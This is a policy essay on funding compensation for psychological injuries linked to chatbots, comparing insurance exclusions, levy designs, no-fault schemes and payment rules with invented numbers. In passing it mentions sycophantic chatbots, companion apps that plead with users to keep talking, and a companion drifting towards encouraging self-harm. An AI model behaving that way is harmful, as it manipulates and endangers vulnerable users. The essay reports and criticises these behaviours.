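Some insurers had already written their own AI exclusions. National Law Review named Hamilton Select and Philadelphia Indemnity as examples in January 2025. Later that year, W. R. Berkley introduced an "absolute" exclusion for policies that protect directors, professionals and pension trustees. It removes coverage for claims arising from any actual or alleged use, deployment or development of AI by anyone.

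It is unclear how many policies now contain these exclusions. Joe Lam, who helped write the ISO forms, said in July that he didn't know how many insurers were adopting them, according to Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026). No court had yet interpreted one of the exclusions in a leading case. Lam argues that exclusions keep insurers in the market, since an underwriter who can't exclude one alarming risk may refuse to cover the company at all.

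Fenwick, a law firm, compares this with the history of cyber insurance. Ordinary policies once covered hacking because nobody had thought to exclude it. Insurers then excluded it and sold separate cyber policies. AI cover seems to be following the same course, but the new policies don't yet cover the companies the families are suing. Testudo, which sells cover through the Lloyd's of London market, planned a policy for businesses that use someone else's AI, including cover for bodily injury from interacting with it. Testudo would not insure AI developers at first because their technology policies already cover them, according to Big "I", but Barnes & Thornburg warns that those policies often exclude bodily injury. An online shop could therefore insure itself against injuries from its customer-service chatbot more easily than the company that built the model could.

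Certification may eventually change this. ElevenLabs, which makes AI voice agents, bought an insurance policy that depends on certification by a company that tests agents for safety and reliability. The policy covers mistakes such as false statements, unauthorised actions and privacy breaches, but Barnes & Thornburg doesn't list psychological injury among them.

### What AI companies have set aside

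OpenAI had secured up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks by October 2025, according to a *Financial Times* report summarised in Insurance Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Eye Using Investor Funds to Settle AI Copyright Lawsuits* (2025). Another person told the newspaper the figure was much lower. If $300 million is right and the policy covers injuries at all, it would pay for 50 verdicts the size of K.G.M.'s, but the same money might also have to cover copyright claims worth billions.

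OpenAI had also considered setting aside investors' money or forming a "captive", an insurance company that it would own. Anthropic was already using its own resources towards a $1.5 billion copyright settlement, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic could use investor funds*. Neither company appears to have announced a reserve for psychological injuries.

A captive insurer sets money aside for claims but doesn't spread the risk, because the company that owns it still bears every loss. Its value to claimants depends on whether the money is legally protected from the company's other creditors if the company fails.

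Insurers hesitate partly because they have little data on AI losses to set prices with, as EconoFact explains. Another problem is that many losses could arrive at once, because an update reaches every user of a chatbot in the same week, whereas a fire in one house seldom spreads across town. If a bad update injured one in every 100,000 users of a chatbot with 100 million, and each lost as much as Dana, the losses from that update would total $150 million.

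### How a pool would work

An insurance pool could deal with some of these problems, but membership would have to be compulsory. Otherwise, the companies with the safest chatbots would have the most reason to leave, and each departure would raise the cost for those that remained.

Legislators would probably exempt the smallest companies from paying. The international fund for oil spills, for example, collects only from those who receive more than 150,000 tonnes of oil by sea in a year. A levy on chatbot companies could use the threshold in Virginia's Senate bill, which is 500,000 monthly users.

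The pool then needs a basis for charging companies. Suppose it must raise $100 million a year from three imaginary companies. The general assistant has 100 million users, $10 billion in revenue and five hours of monthly use per user. The companion app has 5 million users, $100 million in revenue and 40 hours per user. The coding tool has 5 million users, $2 billion in revenue and 30 hours per user.

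| Levy based on | General assistant | Companion app | Coding tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | $91 million | $4.5 million | $4.5 million |
| Revenue | $83 million | $0.8 million | $17 million |
| Hours of use | $59 million | $24 million | $18 million |

Companies can easily afford a revenue levy, but it charges the coding tool 20 times as much as the companion app, even though the companion app is surely riskier. It is also hard to apply to a company like Google, which bundles its chatbot with other products. A levy on users is simple but doesn't account for how people use the product. A levy on hours of use matches the suspected risk most closely, but it takes nearly a quarter of the companion app's revenue.

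The pool also needs reserves, because it owes money long before it pays. If it receives 540 claims a year at $150,000 each and takes three years to decide them, it will have about $243 million of undecided claims at any time. Charging only enough to cover each year's payments would keep levies low at first but make later members pay for earlier injuries.

American nuclear insurance raises most of its money after an accident. Each plant's owner buys about $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, every owner must contribute up to about $166 million per reactor, which brings the total available to roughly $16 billion. This suits an industry with a few rich companies. It would work for OpenAI and Google, but not for a start-up that has run out of money by the time it must contribute.

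Governments can lend to the pool in a bad year and recover the loan through later levies. A grant would be harder to defend, since taxpayers would be covering the losses of some of the world's most valuable companies.

A cheaper arrangement is a pool that pays last, as the oil spill fund does. The shipowner is liable first, up to a limit, and the fund covers what the owner can't pay or isn't required to pay. A last-resort pool for chatbots would help people hurt by insolvent companies, but Dana would first have to win her lawsuit.

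### Closed companies and open-weight models

Companion apps come and go quickly, and a company may have closed by the time someone who fell ill has recovered and found a lawyer. A pool can pay such claims if it collected money while the company was operating. It could also require a deposit from new members or a final payment from companies that leave the market.

Levies are harder to apply to open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. If a small company builds a companion app on one, the pool can charge that company like any other. But if a person runs the model on their own computer, there is no operator to charge, nobody measures the hours of use, and the publisher may be abroad.

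Road accident funds have dealt with a similar problem for decades. Germany's fund pays people hurt by uninsured or unidentified drivers, and insurers contribute according to their share of vehicles. A chatbot pool could likewise pay users of open-weight models. But unlike a driver hit by an unidentified car, a user can choose the source of the harm by running a model with its safeguards removed. The only logs would also be on her own computer, where she could edit them.

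Pool members would object to paying for models that compete with theirs. Charging publishers a fee at release would address that objection, but it could stop universities and small laboratories from publishing models, and foreign companies could ignore it. The fairest rule may be to cover open-weight models that a business offers to the public and leave models that people run themselves to ordinary law.

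### Published proposals

No bill introduced in 2026 appears to create a fund for chatbot victims. The closest proposals are academic and concern AI in general.

In *Who Foots the Bill?* (October 2025), Ha-Chi Tran, then an independent researcher, proposes a no-fault compensation scheme for regulatory sandboxes, programmes in which companies test new technology under official supervision with some rules relaxed. The state would fund the scheme or share its cost. Claimants would have to show that the AI system harmed them, but not that anyone was careless or that the system was defective. She models the scheme on the American vaccine injury compensation programme.

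Tran mainly argues that a government that designs and supervises an experiment shares responsibility for the results. She adds that opaque systems make fault hard to prove, that small companies can't bear the liability alone, particularly in poorer countries, and that the public would trust the experiments more if the government accepted that responsibility. At present the companies carry the risk. Utah's AI programme, for instance, disclaims any state liability for what participants do.

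The scheme would hardly cover the people in the chatbot lawsuits. ChatGPT and Character.AI went straight to the public, without a supervised experiment for which a government could share responsibility. Tran's examples of AI harm are discrimination, disinformation and loss of privacy, which affect whole populations, and do not include psychological injury. The scheme would best fit a mental health chatbot in an official trial.

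There is little evidence so far that strict liability would deter small companies. In *Bridging Liability Gaps in the Age of AI*, Tran (2025) acknowledges that existing rules have not demonstrably held back innovation, and argues for acting before they do. She leaves the scheme's design to later work and lists open questions, including whether it should replace lawsuits, whether states could afford it and how they should divide the cost with industry.

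A European fund proposed in 2024 would pay for death, physical injury and medically recognised psychological harm, without requiring claimants to prove a defect. A list of conditions would speed up simple claims, which one person would decide, while a panel of three would decide complicated ones. Providers of AI systems would finance the fund, or distributors if the provider was outside the EU, on the principle that those who profit from a risk and can reduce it should pay. The fund might also recover money from the company responsible.

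Dana's mania would count as an injury under this design, but her chatbot probably wouldn't count as a cause, because the fund covers only high-risk systems under the EU's AI Act, a category that excludes most assistants and companions. Extending the fund to chatbots would take one sentence of law, but it would raise the question of general causation, because the design covers any injury the system caused and includes no method for determining whether the system caused it.

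The European Parliament suggested compulsory insurance for robots in 2017, along with a compensation fund. In 2020 it proposed that operators of high-risk AI be strictly liable and carry insurance, with a limit of €2 million for death or harm to health. It rejected a publicly funded EU scheme as a way to fill gaps in the insurance. The withdrawn AI Liability Directive would only have required the Commission to reconsider compulsory insurance some years later. The Product Liability Directive doesn't require insurance, so European claimants will soon have a strong right to compensation from companies that may be unable to pay.

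### Evidence from the roads

The main objection to no-fault payment is that it makes companies careless. Tran answers that compensating victims and deterring harm are separate aims, so a law can pursue one without giving up the other. Her argument is sound in principle, but she offers no data to support it.

The largest body of evidence comes from car insurance. In the 1970s about 16 American states restricted lawsuits over road accidents and had each driver's own insurer pay medical costs and lost wages, whoever was at fault. If the threat of being sued makes people drive carefully, deaths should have risen in those states.

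The economist Elisabeth Landes estimated in 1982 that no-fault car insurance laws in the US had increased traffic deaths by between 2% and 15%, with the largest increases in the states that made suing hardest. Paul Zador and Adrian Lund repeated the analysis in 1986 with more data and found no increase. David Loughran of the RAND Corporation also found no clear effect in 2001. In 2004, Alma Cohen and Rajeev Dehejia studied all the states from 1970 to 1998 and estimated an increase of about 6% to 10%.

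Quebec went further in 1978 by abolishing all lawsuits over road injuries. Rose Anne Devlin estimated that fatal accidents rose by nearly 10%. Marc Gaudry also found an increase but blamed much of it on compulsory insurance at flat prices, which charged dangerous drivers no more than careful ones. New Zealand ended such lawsuits in 1974, and Craig Brown found no sign that driving got worse, although fuel shortages and lower speed limits at about the same time make that hard to judge.

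An effect between zero and 10% seems likely. The higher figures for the American states are doubtful because families there could usually still sue over a death. But drivers are a poor guide to companies. A careless driver may be killed or lose his licence. Nobody at a chatbot company is in physical danger from a sycophantic model, so money probably matters more to the company's decisions than to a driver's.

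### Evidence from workplaces

Employers are a closer comparison because they weigh the cost of safety against the cost of injuries. Michael Moore and Kip Viscusi estimated around 1990 that American workplaces would have had roughly a quarter to a third more deaths without workers' compensation. The scheme seems to have made work safer, probably because larger employers' premiums depended on their own injury records.

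Ontario provides a more direct test of experience rating. The province introduced it for construction and forestry in 1984, and Christopher Bruce and Frank Atkins estimated that death rates fell by roughly 40% in construction and 30% in forestry. A 2007 research review by Emile Tompa and colleagues found only moderate evidence that experience rating reduces injuries.

Some of the reduction in reported injuries is not real, because an employer can cut its premium either by preventing accidents or by disputing claims and pressing injured workers not to file. Terry Thomason and Silvana Pozzebon found that companies in Quebec did both. In 2008 the *Toronto Star* reported that Ontario's scheme had paid rebates to companies whose workers had died on the job. Deaths are harder to hide than back injuries, so the estimates for deaths deserve more weight.

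### Keeping the incentive in a chatbot pool

Experience rating can be written as a formula:

Levy = Z × own claims + (1 − Z) × share of everyone's claims

Z is the weight, from 0 to 1, that the pool gives to a company's own record. If a company that normally pays 10% of the pool's costs added a safeguard that prevented one $150,000 injury, it would save $15,000 with Z at 0 and $123,000 with Z at 0.8.

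Z, the weight given to a company's own claims record, can't be high for every company. A company that expects four claims a year will often have two or six by chance, so its levy could triple without any change in its product, whereas a company that expects 400 will usually have between 380 and 420. The pool could set Z near 0.8 for the largest companies and near 0.1 for small ones, but small companies would then need some other incentive to build safely.

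Experience rating could also make companies turn away the people who most need care. A company that pays whenever a heavy user becomes manic can lower its levy by closing a user's account when she mentions her diagnosis. It could also delete logs, avoid telling users about the fund or contest every claim. If logs are missing, the pool can presume the user's version of events is correct, and it can write to users about the fund directly. To stop companies from excluding people with an illness, it could base part of the levy on how well the chatbot responds to signs of crisis. Peart and colleagues found such a wide gap between rival chatbots that a test like theirs could probably distinguish good products from bad ones. The testers would have to keep the scenarios secret and change them often, or companies would train their models to pass.

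Another answer to the objection is to let the pool recover its money from reckless companies, as Germany's workplace insurers already can when an employer causes an accident through gross negligence. Dana would collect her payment first, and the pool could later bring one lawsuit on behalf of hundreds of people, using all their logs. It might help to look, as Yao suggests, for the point in the log where the AI departed from anything the user had authorised. When a companion drifts towards encouraging self-harm without being asked, Yao would apply strict product liability to the developer.

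Whether a pool weakens deterrence also depends on how much lawsuits deter now. Suppose a chatbot injures 100 people, each with losses like Dana's. If three of them sue and win $3 million each, the company pays $9 million. If the pool pays 60 of them $150,000 each and charges the company the full cost, the company also pays $9 million. With smaller verdicts or fewer winners, the pool would deter more. But a pool that barred lawsuits would prevent trials from revealing evidence such as Meta's internal documents about children under 13, which is a good argument for keeping the right to sue.

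Regulation can prevent some of the harm that liability deters poorly. David Levine, Michael Toffel and Matthew Johnson reported in 2012 that randomly chosen safety inspections at Californian workplaces reduced injuries by 9.4% and the cost of claims by 26%. Chatbot companies face no equivalent inspections. A pool could pay for them out of the levy, as some workers' compensation schemes do for workplace safety.

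### A levy on hours

A levy per hour of use would affect how long a company tries to keep people talking, whereas most of the charges above affect how it responds to illness. Under a flat monthly subscription, an extra hour earns nothing directly, but people who talk longer are less likely to cancel, and services that carry advertising earn more from longer use. Companies therefore have a financial reason to build companions that plead with users to stay a little longer.

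Suppose such a feature adds 20 minutes a day for 5 million users, or about 600 million hours a year, and brings in $10 million a year. Funding the $100 million pool above would take a levy of about one cent an hour, so the feature would cost the company $6 million and still be profitable. At ten cents an hour it would cost $60 million, and a sensible company would drop it.

A levy could also rise with use. If the first hour each day were exempt and each later hour cost the company ten cents, it would pay $14 for Dana's three hours a night over ten weeks, instead of about $2 at the flat rate. Vaccine makers pay the same tax on every dose because nobody takes more doses than the schedule requires, but a chatbot company can influence how much people use its product.

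Hours are a rough measure of harm, however, because studies of heavy use have conflicting results and can't separate cause from effect. A levy that rises with use would also apply to a blind person who uses a voice assistant all day, a student who practises Spanish for two hours every evening, and a programmer whose coding tool runs overnight with no one reading its output. The company would pay $36.50 a year for the student, and it might respond by cutting off free users after an hour, including some in the middle of a crisis.

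Legislators could exempt coding tools and count only the time a person spends in conversation. They could also limit the surcharge to the hours between midnight and five in the morning, when long conversations keep people awake and lost sleep can trigger mania. The surcharge would then apply to most of Dana's conversations and not to the student, though night-shift workers would still count as a risk.

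## One group of claims under four payment rules

The size of a fund's levy depends mostly on whom the fund pays, whether it charges companies by the user or by the hour. Dana's case is too unusual to test this on, so this section uses a hypothetical group of claimants.

In this invented example, 10,000 heavy chatbot users develop a diagnosed illness such as mania in one year, and each loses $150,000, as Dana did. Nobody has measured the relative risk in reality, but the example assumes that researchers have found it to be 3 for the 2,000 heaviest users and 1.33 for the other 8,000.

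The usual formula then gives a probability of causation of 67% for the heaviest users and 25% for the others. Chatbots caused about 1,333 cases among the heaviest users and 2,000 among the others, or 3,333 in all. The remaining 6,667 people would have fallen ill anyway, and nobody can identify them. Most of the people whom chatbots injured are in the lower-risk group because that group is four times as large, so a rule that pays only where the evidence is strongest will miss them.

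### What each rule pays

In court, the 8,000 lose because a 25% probability is below the "more likely than not" standard. The 2,000 heaviest users meet it. If half of them can also prove a defect, 1,000 people win $150,000 each, and a 40% deduction for lawyers and experts leaves them $90 million of the $150 million. This overstates what lawsuits would pay, because it assumes that everyone who could win sues.

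An injury table could set its minimum hours so that only the heaviest users qualify. All 2,000 would receive payment without having to prove a defect, at a total cost of $300 million. A fund that paid every heavy user with the diagnosis would cost $1.5 billion.

Proportional payment multiplies each person's loss by the probability that a chatbot caused it. The heaviest users get $100,000 each and the others get $37,500 each, for a total of $500 million.

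| Rule | People paid | Chatbot-caused cases among them | Total paid | Levy per user, with one billion users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lawsuits | 1,000 | 667 | $150 million | None |
| Injury table | 2,000 | 1,333 | $300 million | $0.30 |
| Everyone diagnosed | 10,000 | 3,333 | $1.5 billion | $1.50 |
| Proportional payment | 10,000 | 3,333 | $500 million | $0.50 |

### Who wins and who loses

Paying everyone diagnosed is the only rule that fully compensates all 3,333 injured people. But it also gives $150,000 each to 6,667 people whose illness had nothing to do with a chatbot, while someone with the same illness who never used one gets nothing. That is hard to defend even at a cost of $1.50 per user. A country willing to spend this money might do better to improve sick pay and health care for everyone who becomes manic.

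The 2,000 injured people among the lighter users get nothing from lawsuits or the table. Proportional payment gives them a quarter of their losses, but it gives the injured people among the heaviest users $50,000 less than the table does.

Companies pay the least under lawsuits, $150 million for $500 million of harm. Under proportional payment they pay exactly $500 million, so of the four rules, it gives them the incentive to prevent injuries that most closely matches the harm.

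Proportional payment is much less accurate about who receives the money. Injured people receive $208 million of the $500 million, with $133 million going to those among the heaviest users and $75 million to the rest. Under the table, they receive $200 million of a $300 million total. Proportional payment therefore costs $200 million more to get about $8 million more to injured people, although it spreads the money over all 3,333 of them instead of 1,333.

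Dana talked to her chatbot for three hours a night, so she would probably count among the heaviest users. The sample table entry would still exclude her because of her earlier episodes. Proportional payment would give her $100,000 if the fund used the average probability for heavy users. If the fund made a separate estimate for people with bipolar disorder, the probability could be anywhere from 1% to 50% under the earlier assumptions about her illness, and she would receive between about $1,500 and $75,000. Lawyers would argue about which group a claimant belongs to, much as they now argue about causation.

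### Proportional payment for radiation cancers

British nuclear employers have paid workers roughly in proportion to probability for more than 40 years. According to the trade union Prospect, British Nuclear Fuels and its unions set up the scheme in November 1982, after lawsuits that had upset families, cost both sides a lot of money and, in some cases, lasted more than five years.

The scheme estimates the probability that radiation at work caused a worker's cancer, using the recorded dose and the type of cancer. It pays in full if the probability is 50% or more, three-quarters from 40%, half from 30%, a quarter from 20%, and nothing below 20%. In the invented group, these bands would give the heaviest users the full $150,000 each and the others $37,500 each, for a total of $600 million.

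Without the 20% floor, a person with a 2% probability would be due $3,000, which could easily be less than the cost of checking the claim.

The scheme has stayed small. It had made 75 awards by the end of 1997, or about five a year, according to a minister's answer in Hansard's *HC Deb 16 November 1998 vol 319 cc426-7W* (1998). The scheme had a great advantage over any chatbot scheme, because employers and unions agreed that scientists understood how radiation causes cancer. Chat logs could replace the dose records, but no comparable research links hours of conversation to a risk of mania.

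An American programme for nuclear weapons workers uses the usual formula, which CDC's *Calculating Probability of Causation (PC)* sets out, but treats uncertainty differently. It pays a worker a fixed $150,000 if the upper 99% limit on the probability of causation reaches 50%, even when the best estimate is far lower, and nothing otherwise.

This rule helps claimants most when the research is weakest. If a study estimated the relative risk for the 8,000 lighter users at 1.33 but could not rule out 2, all 10,000 claimants would qualify, and the cost would rise to $1.5 billion. Given current chatbot research, the rule would probably pay almost everyone with a diagnosis.

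Congress chose a simpler rule for people who lived downwind of nuclear tests, paying those who had a listed cancer and had lived in a listed county. The National Research Council's *Expanding RECA Eligibility* (2005) discusses the alternative, a process based on each person's dose and age at exposure and diagnosis. A 50-hour minimum in a compensation table for chatbot harm would work like a county line, because someone with 49 hours would get nothing even though her risk was practically the same.

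### Real overheads

The 40% deduction for lawsuits excludes the cost of the companies' own lawyers, and the other three totals exclude all overhead, so real systems cost a good deal more.

*Tort Costs in America* (McKnight and Hinton, 2022) estimates that 53% of the money spent on American injury claims and similar lawsuits in 2020 reached claimants. The rest, about 88 cents for every dollar of compensation, went to legal fees, administration and insurers' profits. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby that campaigns against lawsuits, published the study. But the study also cites research on insured personal injury claims in Texas that found 75 cents, so 88 cents is not an extreme estimate.

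Nearly half of that spending concerned car accidents, which are much simpler to decide than chatbot cases. Asbestos is a better comparison because it also involves many claimants, many defendants and disputes about disease. *Asbestos Litigation Costs, Compensation, and Alternatives* (Carroll, Hensler and colleagues, 2005) found that claimants had received about 42 cents of each dollar spent up to 2002. Another 31 cents went to defence costs and 27 to claimants' lawyers and related expenses, which amounts to $1.38 of overhead for each dollar claimants received.

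The vaccine programme used to be cheap to run. By HRSA's figures, lawyers' fees and costs were 10 cents per dollar awarded in the 2016 fiscal year and 45 cents in 2025. The Office of Management and Budget (2026) approved $15.2 million for HRSA's own administration in 2026, and adding a similar sum raises the 2025 overhead to about 55 cents. That excludes the special masters and the Justice Department's lawyers. On the widest measure, which uses the trust fund's total spending before refunds, the overhead would be more than a dollar.

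Workers' compensation cost employers $103 billion in 2022 and paid $61.7 billion in benefits, according to the National Academy of Social Insurance's *Workers’ Compensation* (2024), which works out to 67 cents of overhead per dollar of benefits. The 2023 figures in *Workers’ Compensation* (2026) imply about the same ratio. The ratio is rough because employers pay now for benefits that injured workers will receive over many years, while most of this year's cash benefits go to people hurt earlier. The same calculation gave only 28 cents for 2010.

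Insurers' profits explain part of the cost. Private insurers paid or set aside only about 44 cents of each premium dollar for injuries that happened in 2022, the lowest share since at least 1980. Washington's state-run fund spent much more of its premiums on benefits, 81.4% (Washington State Department of Labor & Industries, 2022). Its overhead was 23 cents per dollar of benefits, and some of that overhead paid for workplace safety.

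Estimating the cost of each payment rule requires a comparable existing system. Asbestos litigation is the obvious comparison for chatbot lawsuits, and the vaccine programme for an injury table. A scheme that checks only a diagnosis and some hours of use might cost as little to run as Washington's fund. Proportional payment would bring more disputes over exposure, so the national average for workers' compensation seems a fairer comparison.

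| Rule | Claimants receive | Overhead per dollar received | Total cost | Cost per user | Cost per dollar reaching people whom chatbots injured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lawsuits | $90 million | $1.38 | $214 million | $0.21 | $3.57 |
| Injury table | $300 million | $0.55 | $465 million | $0.47 | $2.33 |
| Everyone diagnosed | $1.5 billion | $0.23 | $1.84 billion | $1.84 | $3.69 |
| Proportional payment | $500 million | $0.67 | $835 million | $0.84 | $4.01 |

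The last column counts both overhead and payments to people whom chatbots did not injure. By this measure, lawsuits lose about as much to lawyers as payment to everyone diagnosed loses to unrelated illness. The table rule is cheapest. Proportional payment looks worst, but at Washington's rate it would cost $2.95, so its ranking depends on who runs it.

The table's advantage also depends on the people it excludes not filing claims. The vaccine programme's payments to lawyers for unsuccessful petitions averaged about $81,000 in 2025. If all 8,000 lighter users filed off-table claims and lost, legal fees at that rate could cost the fund nearly $650 million, more than twice what it paid the injured. A chatbot scheme would need to cap fees for small claims, or group similar claims and decide their shared scientific question once, as the vaccine programme did for autism.

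### Changing the assumptions

The relative risk is one of two assumptions in the example that are especially likely to be wrong. If a better study found that the excess risk was half as large, the relative risk would be 2 for the heaviest users and 1.17 for the others. The same 10,000 people would be ill, but chatbots would have caused only 2,143 of the cases.

The totals also depend on the number of claims. If chatbots injured three times as many people in the same proportions, every total would triple. A harder case is if 20,000 more people apply with the same diagnosis, all of them lighter users whose illness was not caused by a chatbot. Something similar happened with asbestos. Carroll and colleagues report that people without cancer made 90% of new claims, and some evidence suggested that most of them could still carry on their daily activities.

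| Before overhead | Original example | Half the excess risk | 20,000 unrelated claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss that chatbots caused | $500 million | $321 million | $500 million |
| Lawsuits | $150 million | $0 | $150 million |
| Injury table | $300 million | $300 million | $300 million |
| Everyone diagnosed | $1.5 billion | $1.5 billion | $4.5 billion |
| Proportional payment | $500 million | $321 million | $500 million |

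The outcome of lawsuits depends heavily on the relative risk. At exactly 2, the heaviest users' probability of causation is 50%, so nobody wins on group evidence, although chatbots still made more than 2,000 people ill. The table's rules stay the same unless someone revises them, and at this relative risk half its money goes to people whom chatbots did not harm. Revising the table could take years, judging by HHS's long arguments over the vaccine table. The broad fund is sensitive mainly to the number of people who apply.

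Under proportional payment, the total paid matches the harm chatbots caused in both cases, but only if the fund keeps its probabilities up to date. After the 20,000 unrelated claims, the correct probability for lighter users falls from 25% to about 7%, and each of them gets $10,700. If the fund kept paying them $37,500 each, the total would be $1.25 billion. Even with the right probabilities, the unrelated claims reduce payments to the 2,000 lighter users whom chatbots did injure, because these users now share the same $300 million with 26,000 other people.

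A fund also needs a rule for what happens when money runs short. *26 USC 9510* allows vaccine claims to be paid only from the trust fund. This limit matters little at present because the fund could cover about 23 years of awards and lawyers' fees at the 2025 rate. A chatbot fund would start with nothing. If it charged a fixed 50 cents per user and valid claims tripled, it could pay only a third of what it owed, so the heaviest users would get $33,000 instead of $100,000. The trusts set up in asbestos companies' bankruptcies already pay claimants only a fraction of the agreed value.

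### A small payment that keeps the right to sue

A legislature could combine rules. A fund could quickly pay a modest sum to every heavy user with the diagnosis, and those users could still sue, with any award reduced by what the fund had paid.

Suppose the sum is $25,000. For the invented group this costs $250 million, or 25 cents per user. If 1,000 people still win $150,000 each in court, the companies owe each of them another $125,000, which brings the total to $375 million before overhead. A winner who pays a 40% legal fee on the $125,000 keeps $100,000 in all, compared with $90,000 from a lawsuit alone. Someone who loses or never sues still has the $25,000 for rent and treatment.

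Two-thirds of the $250 million would go to people whom chatbots had not harmed, the same share as under the broad fund. But that would be $167 million instead of $1 billion, and the payment doesn't depend on knowing the relative risk. This makes the design unusually well suited to a period when research is poor. The payment could rise later for groups in which researchers had found a clear effect.

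Companies would object that the $25,000 would help pay for lawsuits against them, and to some extent it would, because a claimant could use it to hire a psychiatrist. They would also worry that juries might treat the payment as proof of causation, but the law could keep it out of evidence.

The vaccine programme requires people to claim from it before they sue, but the Congressional Research Service (2026) reports that a growing number of petitioners leave after the 240-day deadline. At least one says her lawyer encouraged her to file only so that she could leave, although she wanted compensation from the programme. In 2025 a federal appeals court ruled that people had to take part in the programme on time before joining the mass litigation. If a chatbot law used the same sequence, people could end up filing with its fund only so that they could sue, particularly if verdicts like K.G.M.'s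 survived appeal. Paying the modest sum within weeks, whether or not the person planned to sue, would avoid this.

The fund could also offer a larger payment in exchange for a release. A lawsuit is worth $45,000 on average to the heaviest users, who each have an even chance of taking home $90,000. Most would accept a proportional offer of $100,000. Those who refused would tend to be people with the most damning chat logs, or bereaved parents who wanted a trial. Companies would then pay a predictable amount for ordinary claims but still face juries and demands for their internal documents in the worst ones. The release would have to be limited to the episode the fund paid for, so that someone who fell ill again after a later model came out could make a new claim.
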